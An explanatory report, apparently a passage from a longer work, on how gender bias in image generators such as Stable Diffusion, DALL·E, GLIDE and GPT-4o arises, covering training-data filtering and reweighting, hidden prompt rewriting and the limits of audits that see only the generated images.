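Some researchers have changed a full-size model's data by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new images. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) reports fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on about 50 reference images for the prompt "nurse". The original model had drawn only women, and the fine-tuned one produced a male nurse. The paper suggests using the same method to train a model from scratch. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) cites Esposito and colleagues, who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models on synthetic images made to be less biased.

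Fine-tuning experiments show that new images can change what a model draws, but they don't identify where the original bias came from. For example, the text encoder could have caused an imbalance that the new training images later covered up.

### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates which training images most influenced a given output. In principle, it is the two-model comparison applied to a single image: train the model without that image and measure how some chosen quantity f changes. With hundreds of millions of images, this would take hundreds of millions of training runs, so researchers estimate the change from one finished model. A common starting point is:

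change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L_i

Here n is the number of training images and L_i is the model's error on image i. ∇ denotes how a quantity responds to small changes in the network's weights, and H describes how the total training error curves around the finished model. An image gets a large score if training on it moved the weights in a direction that also affects f. H is too big to calculate for a large network, so practical methods approximate it.

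Researchers check the scores by removing the highest-scoring images, retraining the model and seeing whether the output changes more than it does after removing the same number of images at random. A more demanding check is to train models on many random subsets of the dataset and compare the predicted changes with the real ones. Both require repeated training, so they are much easier with small models than with large ones.

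Attribution for a single picture is of limited use for studying gender balance, because the training images that most influenced a picture of a male engineer may have affected his helmet or the lighting rather than his gender. A better choice for f would be how much more easily the model produces men than women for "engineer". The researcher could then add up the scores of all the training images of male engineers to estimate their combined influence on that difference.

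Adding scores works poorly when images overlap. If two websites use the same stock photograph, removing either copy changes little because the other remains, so both get low scores. Removing both could have a much larger effect. LAION contains many such repeats, so this would be a practical problem for Stable Diffusion.

The method also needs the training set, since it calculates a score for each training image. Similar pictures from another collection won't work, because the model may never have trained on them. Outsiders therefore can't use the method without the developer's images. For Stable Diffusion 1, they have the model's weights and the list of images, although some of the links are dead.

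### From small models to a full-size generator

The CLIP experiments are the more relevant of the two kinds of retraining because Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a CLIP model trained on captions from the web. Based on their results, rebalancing the encoder's training data would probably weaken its link between men and engineering. But CLIP only scores how well images and texts match, so the size of the reduction is a poor guide to how many more women a generator would draw.

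The face models generate images, but they were trained on far less data than Stable Diffusion, whose aesthetic subset of about 600 million images is more than 8,000 times the size of FFHQ. A few points of amplification in a small model without prompts could be larger or smaller in a model that uses prompts.

OpenAI compared versions of DALL·E 2 trained on filtered and unfiltered data, but the filters were meant to remove graphic and explicit images, not to change the gender balance. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that retrains a full-size image generator from scratch and changes only the gender balance or the gender words in its training data. Girrbach and colleagues left experiments with rebalanced data to future work.

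The compute required is one obstacle. If the batch size stayed at 2,048, Stable Diffusion 1.4 processed about 2.4 billion images during training, counting repeats, and three runs on each of two datasets would process more than 14 billion. A smaller test would start from the public v1-2 checkpoint and repeat only the last 225,000 steps, about a fifth of the full training, once with the original captions and once with the gender words removed. If associations in diffusion models change as gradually as they do in CLIP, this test would capture only part of the effect, but any consistent difference between the two models' images of engineers would come from the captions.

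## DALL·E: withheld data, a published filtering experiment and rewritten prompts

OpenAI has the images, captions and computers that outsiders would need for such an experiment. In 2022 it published a comparison of two models, one trained on its full data and one on a filtered version. It did not publish the data, so outsiders cannot count the women among DALL·E's training images of engineers, as they have done for Stable Diffusion's.

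### What OpenAI has said about the images

OpenAI gave the most detail about the training data for the first DALL·E. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) describes 250 million image–text pairs collected from the internet. These include Conceptual Captions, a public collection, and part of YFCC100M, another public collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Anyone can count the men and women in Conceptual Captions, but its 3.3 million pairs make up only about 1.3% of the total.

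*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) used the same dataset to train a diffusion model, the forerunner of DALL·E 2. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) used it for the image-making parts of DALL·E 2 and trained a new CLIP model on about 650 million images. But this training data was for a research version of DALL·E 2. The public used a production version trained on a larger dataset, which the paper describes only as "filtered for aesthetic quality and safety".

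OpenAI wrote in a post about its data filters that it trained DALL·E 2 on "hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet". The World Economic Forum's *Give this AI a few words of description* (2022) adds that OpenAI licensed some of the images. In these descriptions, OpenAI did not list the websites or give figures for the share of women in any job.

OpenAI applied at least two kinds of filter to the production dataset, for safety and for aesthetics, and they could have shifted the gender balance in opposite directions. The safety filters removed more images of women than of men. The aesthetic filter might have done the reverse, since a high cut-off on LAION's aesthetic score favoured images whose captions mention women. But OpenAI's aesthetic filter may have worked differently from LAION's, and the company has not published a gender count for it.

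OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data. If many of them were stock photographs, removing them could have changed the gender balance of the training images for some jobs. OpenAI trained one model on the full dataset and another on the deduplicated one, and asked people which model's pictures they preferred. It did not report whether the two models generated different shares of men and women.

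### Two models and the prompt "a ceo"

The safety filters targeted graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI first trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of pictures to remove and pictures to keep, then improved the classifiers by having people label difficult cases. It set the threshold to catch nearly every violent or sexual picture and accepted many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content policy.

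To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent material, as intended, but also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two reasons. The dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been more likely to flag ordinary pictures of women by mistake. Either way, images of women would have made up a smaller share of the filtered model's training data.

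The filters processed only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions to check what the filters had removed. It compared how often a few words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

### Why the word counts do not fully explain the CEOs

These reductions are modest. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up 47.8% of their combined occurrences afterwards. If women were 20% of the CEOs in the original data and the filter removed people at these average rates, women would still be 18.6% afterwards, so the filter would not have turned a majority of men into almost only men.

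The filter may have removed women from pictures of CEOs at a higher rate than from the dataset as a whole, and guidance could then have magnified the loss. By the simple arithmetic of guidance described earlier, the odds of drawing a woman rather than a man are:

O_w = O_∅^(1 − w) × O_y^w

Here O_∅ is the odds for an empty prompt, O_y is the odds for "a ceo" without guidance, and w is the guidance scale. If the filter reduces O_∅ and O_y by the same factor, O_w falls by that factor at any guidance scale. If the filter reduces only O_y, guidance amplifies the reduction.

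Suppose O_y falls by 30% and O_∅ stays the same. A model that drew 20% women before filtering would draw about 15% at a guidance scale of 1 and about 8% at a scale of 3, which Nichol and colleagues used for many of their pictures. They also observed that guidance strengthened biases in a smaller GLIDE model, although their example was religious buildings, not gender.

Chance could also have played a part. OpenAI did not report how many pictures of CEOs it generated, what guidance scale it used or what percentage of the pictures showed women. It describes only one model for each dataset, so some of the difference could come from random variation between training runs. Chance probably doesn't explain all of it, because the word counts show that the filter removed more mentions of women.

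Like the caption counts for LAION, these also miss any picture whose caption does not mention gender.

### Reweighting the images that remained

OpenAI then tried to reverse the filter's side effect by making some of the remaining images count for more in training. It gave the example of a dataset with 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs. If a filter removes 50 of the cats and 75 of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining photographs show cats, so a model trained on them will probably draw more cats than dogs. Counting each dog photograph twice restores the original balance.

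A real dataset has too many categories for anyone to set the weights by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to do it. The classifier received images drawn equally from the dataset before and after filtering, and estimated which of the two each image came from. OpenAI then calculated:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

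The formula gives the same result as the simpler solution for cats and dogs. Dogs are half of the unfiltered photographs and a third of the filtered ones, so a dog photograph has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered set and gets a weight of 1.5. A cat photograph has a 43% chance and gets a weight of 0.75. Each dog photograph therefore counts twice as much as each cat photograph.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple by building it on a small CLIP model. A classifier that learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, so the weights would correct nothing. A simpler one detects only broad changes, such as pictures of women becoming less common.

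OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. On the examples where the company had found bias, the model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model, though OpenAI gave no percentages.

OpenAI also repeated the word count using the weights. Relative to the original data, the post now gives the reductions for "man" and "woman" as 1% and −1% (a small increase). It is unclear which figure belongs to which word, because the post also gives the earlier reductions for "man" and "woman" as 14% and 6%, the reverse of the order it used before. OpenAI probably just switched the two words. Either way, the gap between them shrank from eight percentage points to two.

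The weights came from the images alone, so the captions provided a partly independent check. But reweighting was only meant to restore the balance that existed before filtering. If women were 20% of the CEOs in the original data, perfect weights would bring them back to 20%, not 50%. OpenAI described fixing bias in the original dataset as a difficult problem beyond the scope of the post.

### The imbalance that was there before the filter

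The experiment is good evidence that a data filter can make a gender imbalance worse, because OpenAI changed the data and kept the training settings the same. It does not explain why the unfiltered model already drew more men than women. OpenAI wrote that it expected most of this bias to reflect the training data, but it did not publish a count of the men and women in images captioned "ceo" or train a model on balanced data to test this.

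The expectation is reasonable for GLIDE, because Nichol and colleagues trained its text encoder as part of the model, whereas Stable Diffusion 1 reuses the encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. If the two test models had the same design as GLIDE, their bias could not have come from a pretrained encoder. The network and the guidance could still have added to it.

DALL·E 2 works differently from GLIDE, so the results for GLIDE may not fully apply to it. One network, called the prior, turns the caption into the kind of numerical description that CLIP gives an image, and a second network turns that description into a picture. In the research version, the prior produced two descriptions each time and kept the one closer to the caption by CLIP's measure.

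This choice could have added to an imbalance. If the prior produced a woman 30% of the time for "ceo" and CLIP always scored men as the better match, a woman would appear only when both descriptions were of women, which would happen 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. CLIP's scores are unlikely to favor men that consistently, so the real effect would be smaller. Ramesh and colleagues said more research was needed on how the new design affects the biases a model learns.

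Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported the drop in images of women after filtering as a finding about DALL·E 2, but the experiment OpenAI described in detail used GLIDE. About 400 people had access to DALL·E 2 when the article appeared, so few outsiders could examine the images it produced.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment without the dataset. The GLIDE image generator that Nichol and colleagues released is no substitute. It has 300 million parameters, compared with 3.5 billion in the main model, and they trained it on a largely separate collection of images after filtering out pictures of people. It never produced a recognisable human in their tests, so it can't be used to study images of CEOs.

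Even this model had learned some gender stereotypes. It drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys". Removing people from the pictures did not prevent this, presumably because the word "girls" still appeared more often in captions on pictures of pink toys.

### Words added to the user's prompt

OpenAI introduced a different kind of correction on 18 July 2022, according to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022). The company announced that DALL·E 2 would now draw people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population, but it did not explain how.

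Within days, users worked out how OpenAI was changing their prompts. Andy Baio, who later helped build the search engine for LAION's images, gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some prompts, and that the model had drawn them on the sign as its text.

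New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. Zhang asked for pixel art of a person with a sign and ended the prompt with "that says". DALL·E 2 drew a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". A longer prompt about a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Image generators of the time rarely produced readable words that were not in the prompt, so these words were strong evidence of hidden additions to the prompts.

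An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the practice to New Scientist. If a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, the system added them, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI gave "CEO" as an example of such a prompt. Typing "a ceo" into DALL·E 2 after the change could therefore produce a very different mix of people from the one in the GLIDE experiment, even if the image-making model had not changed.

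OpenAI reported that users were "12x more likely" to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, but did not give the percentages behind this figure. If the figure compares two percentages, the first cannot have been higher than about 8.3%, since twelve times that is 100%. An increase from 1% to 12% would fit, as would one from 8% to 96%. The question also combined gender with race and other traits, so the result can't be used to work out how the share of women changed.

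Offert and Phan argue that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". This is a fair description of the method, since adding words to prompts did not change the training data or the network. The method may have worked well for users who wanted pictures of different kinds of people, but it created a new problem for research on the causes of bias.

### How rewriting hides what a model learned

Suppose the system adds a gender to a fraction q of the prompts, and a fraction a of those additions are female. Suppose also that the model always draws the gender it is told to, and draws women a fraction m of the time when the prompt gives no gender. The share of women in the pictures is then:

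G = qa + (1 − q)m

Only m depends on what the model learned about the job. If the system adds a gender to every prompt, m drops out of the formula, and the pictures show only which genders the system added.

If it rewrites just some of the prompts, outsiders need to know both q and a to work out m. The two invented systems below produce the same share of women among engineers:

| | System A | System B |
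|---|---|---|
| Prompts given a gender (q) | 60% | 20% |
| Female share of the added genders (a) | 50% | 50% |
| Share of women without an added gender (m) | 10% | 30% |
| **Share of women in the pictures (G)** | **34%** | **34%** |

Without prompt rewriting, System B would draw women three times as often as System A. A researcher who saw only the pictures made from rewritten prompts could not tell the two systems apart, and might wrongly conclude that they had learned from similar data.

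Rewriting also changes which training images matter, because a prompt that names a gender relies more on images whose captions also name one. A system can therefore produce a good balance of men and women even if its model would produce almost all men when given the prompt "an engineer". Researchers could avoid these difficulties by sending their prompts to the model unchanged, but only if OpenAI provided a way to turn off the rewriting.

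### ChatGPT as the author of DALL·E 3's prompts

OpenAI made prompt rewriting a normal part of the product with DALL·E 3, released in October 2023. Users typed a request into ChatGPT, and its language model wrote a longer prompt for the image generator. OpenAI used this step to add visual detail and to specify a more diverse range of people.

OpenAI also loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for the worst material. It said this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. This fits the GLIDE experiment, but OpenAI's system card gives no figures for the effect, and the company changed much else between DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

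In an early trial, DALL·E 3's pictures of people were mostly of young white women. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts. It illustrated the result with "A portrait of a veterinarian", which ChatGPT expanded into several scenes both before and after the change. Because ChatGPT had rewritten the prompts even for the earlier pictures, those pictures are not a clean measure of what the image generator had learned.

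OpenAI scored several versions of the rewriting system on how well they followed its guidelines. New instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting step by GPT-4 would have raised it to 75.3. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores combine several tasks and are meaningful only relative to one another, so they cannot be converted into a share of women.

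Early versions of the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that did not call for any, or gave human traits to nonhuman things. OpenAI also acknowledged that rewriting could change the meaning of a user's prompt and introduce biases of its own.

Research on open models supports that last concern. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt. These generators also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. When the researchers removed it, the encoded versions of neutral job prompts became less strongly associated with either gender. The training data and the network were unchanged, so the instructions must have caused the difference.

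The researchers also converted the encoded prompts back into text and found gendered words that the user had not typed. The traits in this text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, which is hard to interpret because with two genders, random guesses would match about half the time. Their method for reducing bias provides better evidence. It writes a new system prompt for each request, and it made the pictures more varied without changing the image generator.

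Park and colleagues also found more demographic bias in four systems built on language models than in four without them. This comparison is weaker evidence about the cause, because the two groups also differ in their training images. But the tests on system prompts show that hidden instructions can increase an imbalance as well as reduce one.

### Gemini's German soldiers

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it generated racially diverse German soldiers when asked for pictures from the Second World War. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes this as an effort to increase diversity that backfired, and quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying, "We definitely messed up on the image generation." Meta's image generator drew criticism for similar pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

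Nearly all photographs of German soldiers from that war show white men, so Gemini is very unlikely to have learned to draw such varied soldiers from its training images. The mistake was easy to see because people know roughly what the soldiers looked like. A similar correction to pictures of "a scientist" would be less noticeable, since a mixed group of scientists looks plausible. A user could easily conclude from those pictures that the training data was balanced.

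The episode was mainly about race, but the same reasoning applies to gender. Once a developer has corrected a product's pictures, an even split between men and women could come from balanced training images, words added to the prompt or later tuning. An uneven split is also hard to interpret, because the correction may have reduced an imbalance or reversed it.

### The gender figures for GPT-4o

OpenAI published its most detailed gender figures in March 2025, in the system card for image generation in GPT-4o. It compared the new system with DALL·E 3 on prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI reported these results:

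| | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Female | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| Shannon entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The third row of results comes from running each prompt 20 times. For 54% of the individual prompts, GPT-4o drew people of the same gender every time. The other 46% could still be very uneven, since a prompt that produced one woman and 19 men counted as mixed. A model that draws women 5% of the time for some job has a 64% chance of drawing at least one in 20 attempts.

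Shannon entropy measures how evenly the pictures are divided. For a share p of women, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. A split of 79% to 21% has an entropy of about 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27 for GPT-4o, probably because it calculated entropy for each prompt and averaged the results. If eight prompts produced only men and two produced only women, 20% of the people would be women, but the average entropy would be 0. The low figure therefore suggests that GPT-4o still drew mostly one gender for a typical prompt, and that the overall share of women came partly from a few prompts that produced mostly women.

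In this test, 86% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were men, which seems to contradict OpenAI's 2023 statement that the model tended to draw women by default. The prompts may explain the difference, since people in the early trial asked for whatever they liked, while the later test used short descriptions such as "a doctor". OpenAI had also tuned its prompt rewriting between the two, and may have made other changes to the product.

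Neither result measures the gender balance of DALL·E 3's training images. The later test ran through ChatGPT, which decided whether to call the image generator and, if it did, wrote the prompt. The 86% is therefore the share of men after a correction meant to make the pictures more diverse. The share might have been even higher without that correction, but OpenAI did not publish the comparison.

The improvement in GPT-4o is equally hard to trace to a cause, because OpenAI replaced the separate diffusion model with one built into GPT-4o and presumably changed the training data as well. OpenAI planned to improve the model further by adding more diverse examples during post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run. These examples would change the model itself, so researchers could not avoid their effect by bypassing the prompt rewriting.

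OpenAI also tested for the kind of mistake that Gemini had made. It used prompts such as "The founding fathers", where little variation would be historically accurate, and checked whether the people in the pictures had the expected traits. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o scored 97%. Together with the gender figures, these scores give some idea of how OpenAI balanced variety against accuracy.

### The system cards of 2026

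OpenAI did not publish comparable results for its next major image generators. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, has no section on training data and no figures on gender or race. It focuses on whether the product blocks harmful pictures.

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 includes a paragraph on data, but it is too general to help with questions about gender. In it, OpenAI names the broad kinds of source mentioned earlier and says that it filters the data for quality, removes some personal information and uses classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content. It does not give the number of images, their proportions or the share that the filters removed.

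The safety results are much more detailed. OpenAI compares two versions of the new model with Images 2.0 in nine categories of forbidden content, including sexual images, hate and self-harm, and reports how often each system blocked or avoided an unsafe picture. None of these tests measures how often the models draw men or women for a neutral prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the share of women has risen or fallen since GPT-4o.

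The filters for sensitive content serve a similar purpose to the ones that removed more images of women than of men in 2022. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it checked the new filters for this effect or reweighted the remaining images.

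## Audits that see only the generated images

OpenAI's latest system cards contain no gender figures, so anyone who wants to know how often its products depict women has to generate images and count the women in them. Most research on gender in image generators works this way, even when part of the training data is public. In the survey by Wan and colleagues, 32 of 36 papers examined gender, and 23 of those 32 looked at occupations. The researchers usually wrote the prompts themselves and counted the men and women in the results.

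Researchers can run these audits without the developer's help, and with enough images they can measure a gender imbalance to within a few percentage points. Many also offer an explanation for the imbalance, usually the training data, but the explanation is much harder to support than the measurement.

### 2.3 million pictures of everyday life

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, went well beyond occupations. Girrbach and Alaniz also worked on the labelling of LAION-400M, but this audit used no training data. The team compiled 3,217 prompts of four kinds:

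- 1,405 activities that US workers had recently done, such as mowing the lawn
- 737 places, such as a classroom or a jewellery shop
- 500 physical objects, such as a pillow or a violin
- 575 occupations from the list kept by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

Each prompt began with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". The researchers made 40 images for each wording with each of five image generators that anyone can download: Flux, its faster version Flux-Schnell, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 3.5 Medium and 3.5 Large. This produced 3,217,000 images.

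A detection program found the people in each image, and the vision-language model InternVL2-8B labelled their perceived gender. The model received only the cropped person, so a kitchen or a garage in the background could not influence the label. Its labels matched the human ones on 228 of the 229 images that annotators had already labelled.

The researchers discarded images that showed no people, no one of recognisable gender, or both men and women. This left 2,293,295 images, about 71% of the total. They also dropped a prompt for a given model if fewer than 100 of its 200 images remained. The results therefore leave out mixed groups, which could matter for prompts about parties or family life.

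The table gives the average share of women across the five models for some of the most lopsided groups of prompts:

| | More women | More men |
|---|---|---|
| **Activities** | Baby care 88%, crafting 85% | Football 2%, mowing 3% |
| **Places** | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Places for cars 7%, baseball grounds 7% |
| **Objects** | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
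| **Occupations** | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Installation about 0%, construction 1% |

All five models drew more men than women overall. For objects, the share of women clustered around 40%, and few objects produced only one gender. Places leaned heavily towards men. Occupations were the most polarised group, and most produced only men. Most researchers have tested only occupations, so they have been looking at an extreme case.

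The pictures of housework followed traditional gender roles. Women appeared in 68% of the pictures of laundry and 66% of the pictures of dishwashing, but in only 5% of the pictures of outdoor work on the house. They appeared in 34% of the pictures for prompts about regular paid work and 24% for general prompts about money.

Some results did not fit common stereotypes. Earlier research had found that people associate some instruments, such as the flute and the violin, with women. Those two had the highest shares of women among the musical instruments, but women appeared in only 27% of the pictures across all the instruments. The models seem to default to men unless a word is strongly associated with women.

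The opening words made little difference on average, although "an individual" produced somewhat more men than the others. A few prompts were not really gender-neutral, but too few to affect the overall pattern. For example, one group of activities mentioned a son, and its images showed 2% women.

### Two smaller audits

In 2023, Naik and Nushi compared images from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 with US labour statistics. The share of women in an occupation's images tended to rise with their share of its workforce, with correlations of 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. But the share in the images was within five percentage points of the official figure for few of the 43 occupations.

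Small samples explain some of the misses. Naik and Nushi used 50 images per occupation. If a model had exactly a 50% chance of generating a woman in each image, only about half of such samples would come within five points of 50% women. But many gaps were too large to be explained by sample size. For example, DALL·E 2 generated almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers.

The two models also differed on the simplest prompt, "person". DALL·E 2 generated images of men 70% of the time, while Stable Diffusion generated images of women 66% of the time.

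In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah tested 30 roles, mostly occupations, with 50 images each. They used DALL·E 3, Meta's Emu, and two Stability AI models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. Both Stability AI models drew only men as CEOs, and 98% of Emu's CEOs were men. But DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 roles. Women made up 78% of its CEOs and 82% of its surgeons.

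Hammad and Sowah could see one likely reason, because OpenAI's programming interface returned the prompt it had used. That prompt always differed from the one they had typed. In one case, "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they asked the system to leave the prompt alone, it still rewrote it as a description of a Middle Eastern man.

They write that OpenAI's secrecy about its data and design makes it hard to tell which explains the differences between models. Later in the paper, however, they describe the algorithms as "simply mirrors" of the biases in the training data. Their results for DALL·E 3 count against this, since the rewritten prompts could specify a gender before the image generator ran.

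OpenAI's later test of DALL·E 3 found 86% men. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two tests, or ChatGPT may have rewritten prompts differently from the programming interface. Someone who assumed that the images had the same gender balance as the training data would conclude from the earlier test that the data contained mostly women, and from OpenAI's test that it contained mostly men.

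### Why the share of women does not reveal its cause

The difficulty applies to any image generator whose inner steps are hidden, whether or not it rewrites prompts. The argument has four steps:

1. The share of women in the generated images depends on the images the developer collected and on every later stage, from filtering to prompt rewriting.
2. Each of these can raise or lower the share.
3. An audit of the generated images measures the share only after all of them have had their effect.
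4. Different combinations can therefore produce the same share, and the measurement alone cannot tell them apart.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A quantity is not identified if two different values of it would produce exactly the same observations. Combining the earlier formulas for filtering and prompt rewriting makes the problem visible:

G = qa + (1 − q) × h(pf / [pf + (1 − p)m])

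G is the share of women in the generated images, p is their share in the collected images, and f and m are the fractions of women's and men's pictures that the filter keeps. As before, q is the fraction of prompts to which a gender is added, and a is the female share of those additions. The new function h represents the combined effect of the encoder, network, guidance and tuning on the share left after filtering. An outside auditor measures G and wants to know p, but f, m, h, q and a are unknown.

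The three invented systems below all draw women in 10% of their pictures of engineers:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the collected images | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Women after filtering | 10% | 18% | 5% |
| Women drawn when the prompt is unchanged | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Prompts rewritten to say "woman" | None | None | 5.3% |
| **Women in the generated images** | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |

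System A has no filter that affects gender, and it copies its training data faithfully.

System B starts with far more women, 25 for every 75 men. Its filter removes 40% of the pictures of women and 10% of the pictures of men, leaving 15 women for every 67.5 men, or about 18% women. The model then halves the odds of drawing a woman, from 2:9 to 1:9.

When System C leaves a prompt unchanged, 5% of the engineers it draws are women, as in its training data. But it adds the word "woman" to about one prompt in 19, which raises the overall share of women to about 10%. The altered prompts contribute 5.3 percentage points of that share, and the unchanged prompts contribute 4.7.

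How to change the result depends on its cause. In System B, removing the filter would raise the share of women to about 14%. In System C, turning off the rewriting would halve the share of women. Neither step is available in System A, whose developer would need different training images or some new correction.

Generating more images does not help an auditor tell the three systems apart. A measured share of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points with 200 images and 0.4 points with 20,000, but the more precise figure still fits all three systems.

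Assuming without evidence that a model copies its data can give the wrong figure. Stable Diffusion 1 came close to matching the gender balance of its data when the prompts were training captions, but with short prompts it exaggerated the imbalance by an average of 12.6 points. If 10% of the people in such a model's pictures are women, the share in its training data could be anywhere from about 10% to 23%, even without a filter or rewriting. The gap for a single occupation can be larger.

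### What generated images can establish

An audit can show beyond reasonable doubt that an imbalance exists. If a model drew men and women equally often, a sample of 50 pictures would split 33 to 17 or more unevenly less than 5% of the time. Hammad and Sowah found statistically significant imbalances in more than 110 of roughly 120 combinations of model and role.

Audits can also show how an imbalance changes with the wording of the prompt. Hammad and Sowah got mostly women for "a person cooking in the kitchen" and for teachers, but mostly men for "a chef" and for professors. Raza and colleagues asked Google's Imagen 4.0 for software engineers and got no women, but when they added instructions to show diverse people, 90% were women. The same instructions lowered the share of women among nurses from 100% to 40%. These figures come from 10 images each, so only the largest shifts are informative.

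Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade drew only men as doctors and only women as nurses. A preference for men that is the same for every prompt cannot produce that result, so the models must treat the two words differently.

Hidden prompt rewriting can't explain the gender associations in the audit by Girrbach and colleagues, because the researchers ran the models themselves. The associations must have come from training, which includes the training images and their captions, the text encoder's own data and any later tuning. The audit is therefore evidence that the models learned these associations from data, but it doesn't show which data or how lopsided that data was.

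Guidance also doesn't fully explain the gender imbalance in these models' images. Flux-Schnell needs only four sampling steps and uses no guidance when it generates images, yet its pictures of occupations were about as imbalanced as those of Flux. Its training could still have introduced some effect of guidance.

Generated images can put an upper limit on how often a system adds a gender to prompts. If a system adds "woman" to 20% of its prompts and the model generates what they describe, at least 20% of the images will show women. Naik and Nushi got almost no women from DALL·E 2 for "CEO", a prompt OpenAI had said its system would modify. Whatever else affected those images, OpenAI can't have added "female" to more than a few of the prompts. Naik and Nushi used the API, which may have handled prompts differently from the public website.

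A model that draws only men for a job also can't be copying balanced data. If its developer reports that the training images were balanced, some other step must have removed the women.

### Labour statistics as a stand-in for training data

Auditors who cannot see the training data often compare the share of women in a model's images with the official workforce figure. Whether the images match that figure or show a larger imbalance, the comparison cannot establish if the model copied its training data or exaggerated the imbalance in it, because the data may differ from the workforce.

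About 40% of US dentists are women, according to the labour statistics that Girrbach and colleagues used. With the "face" prompt, 41.4% of the dentists Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated were women. That is close to the real share, but 17 points below the share of women among dentists in the sampled training images, a gap that an audit of the generated images alone would miss.

The gender balance in web photographs may differ from that in the workforce. Hammad and Sowah cite research on Google Images in which women appeared in only 38% of the top results across 3,495 social categories, such as occupations.

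Girrbach and colleagues had workforce figures for 365 of their occupations. They counted how often the pictures increased the share of whichever gender held most of the jobs, which they call amplification. The comparison is with the workforce, so it differs from bias amplification as measured against training images. Their percentages can be converted into the share of occupations in each group for which the pictures exaggerated the majority:

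| Model | Occupations held mostly by men | Occupations held mostly by women |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models made most male-dominated jobs even more male. Results for female-dominated jobs were mixed. The researchers write that the Stable Diffusion models more often reduced the female majority, although their figures show this for only two of the three.

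"Reduced" can also be misleading. If women hold 60% of the jobs in an occupation and a model draws only men, the method counts the female majority as reduced, even though the images are more lopsided than the workforce. Some of the apparent moderation in the right-hand column may come from occupations where most workers are women but most of the people in the images are men.

The pattern reveals little about where the extra men came from. Women may make up a smaller share of the people pictured in these jobs on the web than of the people who do them, and the models may have reproduced that imbalance. Guidance may also have added men in the models that use it, since in the later FLUX.2 it strengthened male majorities much more reliably than female ones.

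Even a high correlation with labour statistics is weak evidence about training data, because nearly any large collection of web images would reflect who does which job. Like the R² for LAION-400M, the correlation also does not show whether a model exaggerates.

### Comparing one model with another

A second shortcut is to conclude that two models must have learned from different data because they generate different numbers of women. Girrbach and colleagues write in their conclusion that the differences between their five models are "likely also due to different training data". This is plausible, but the models also differed in other ways.

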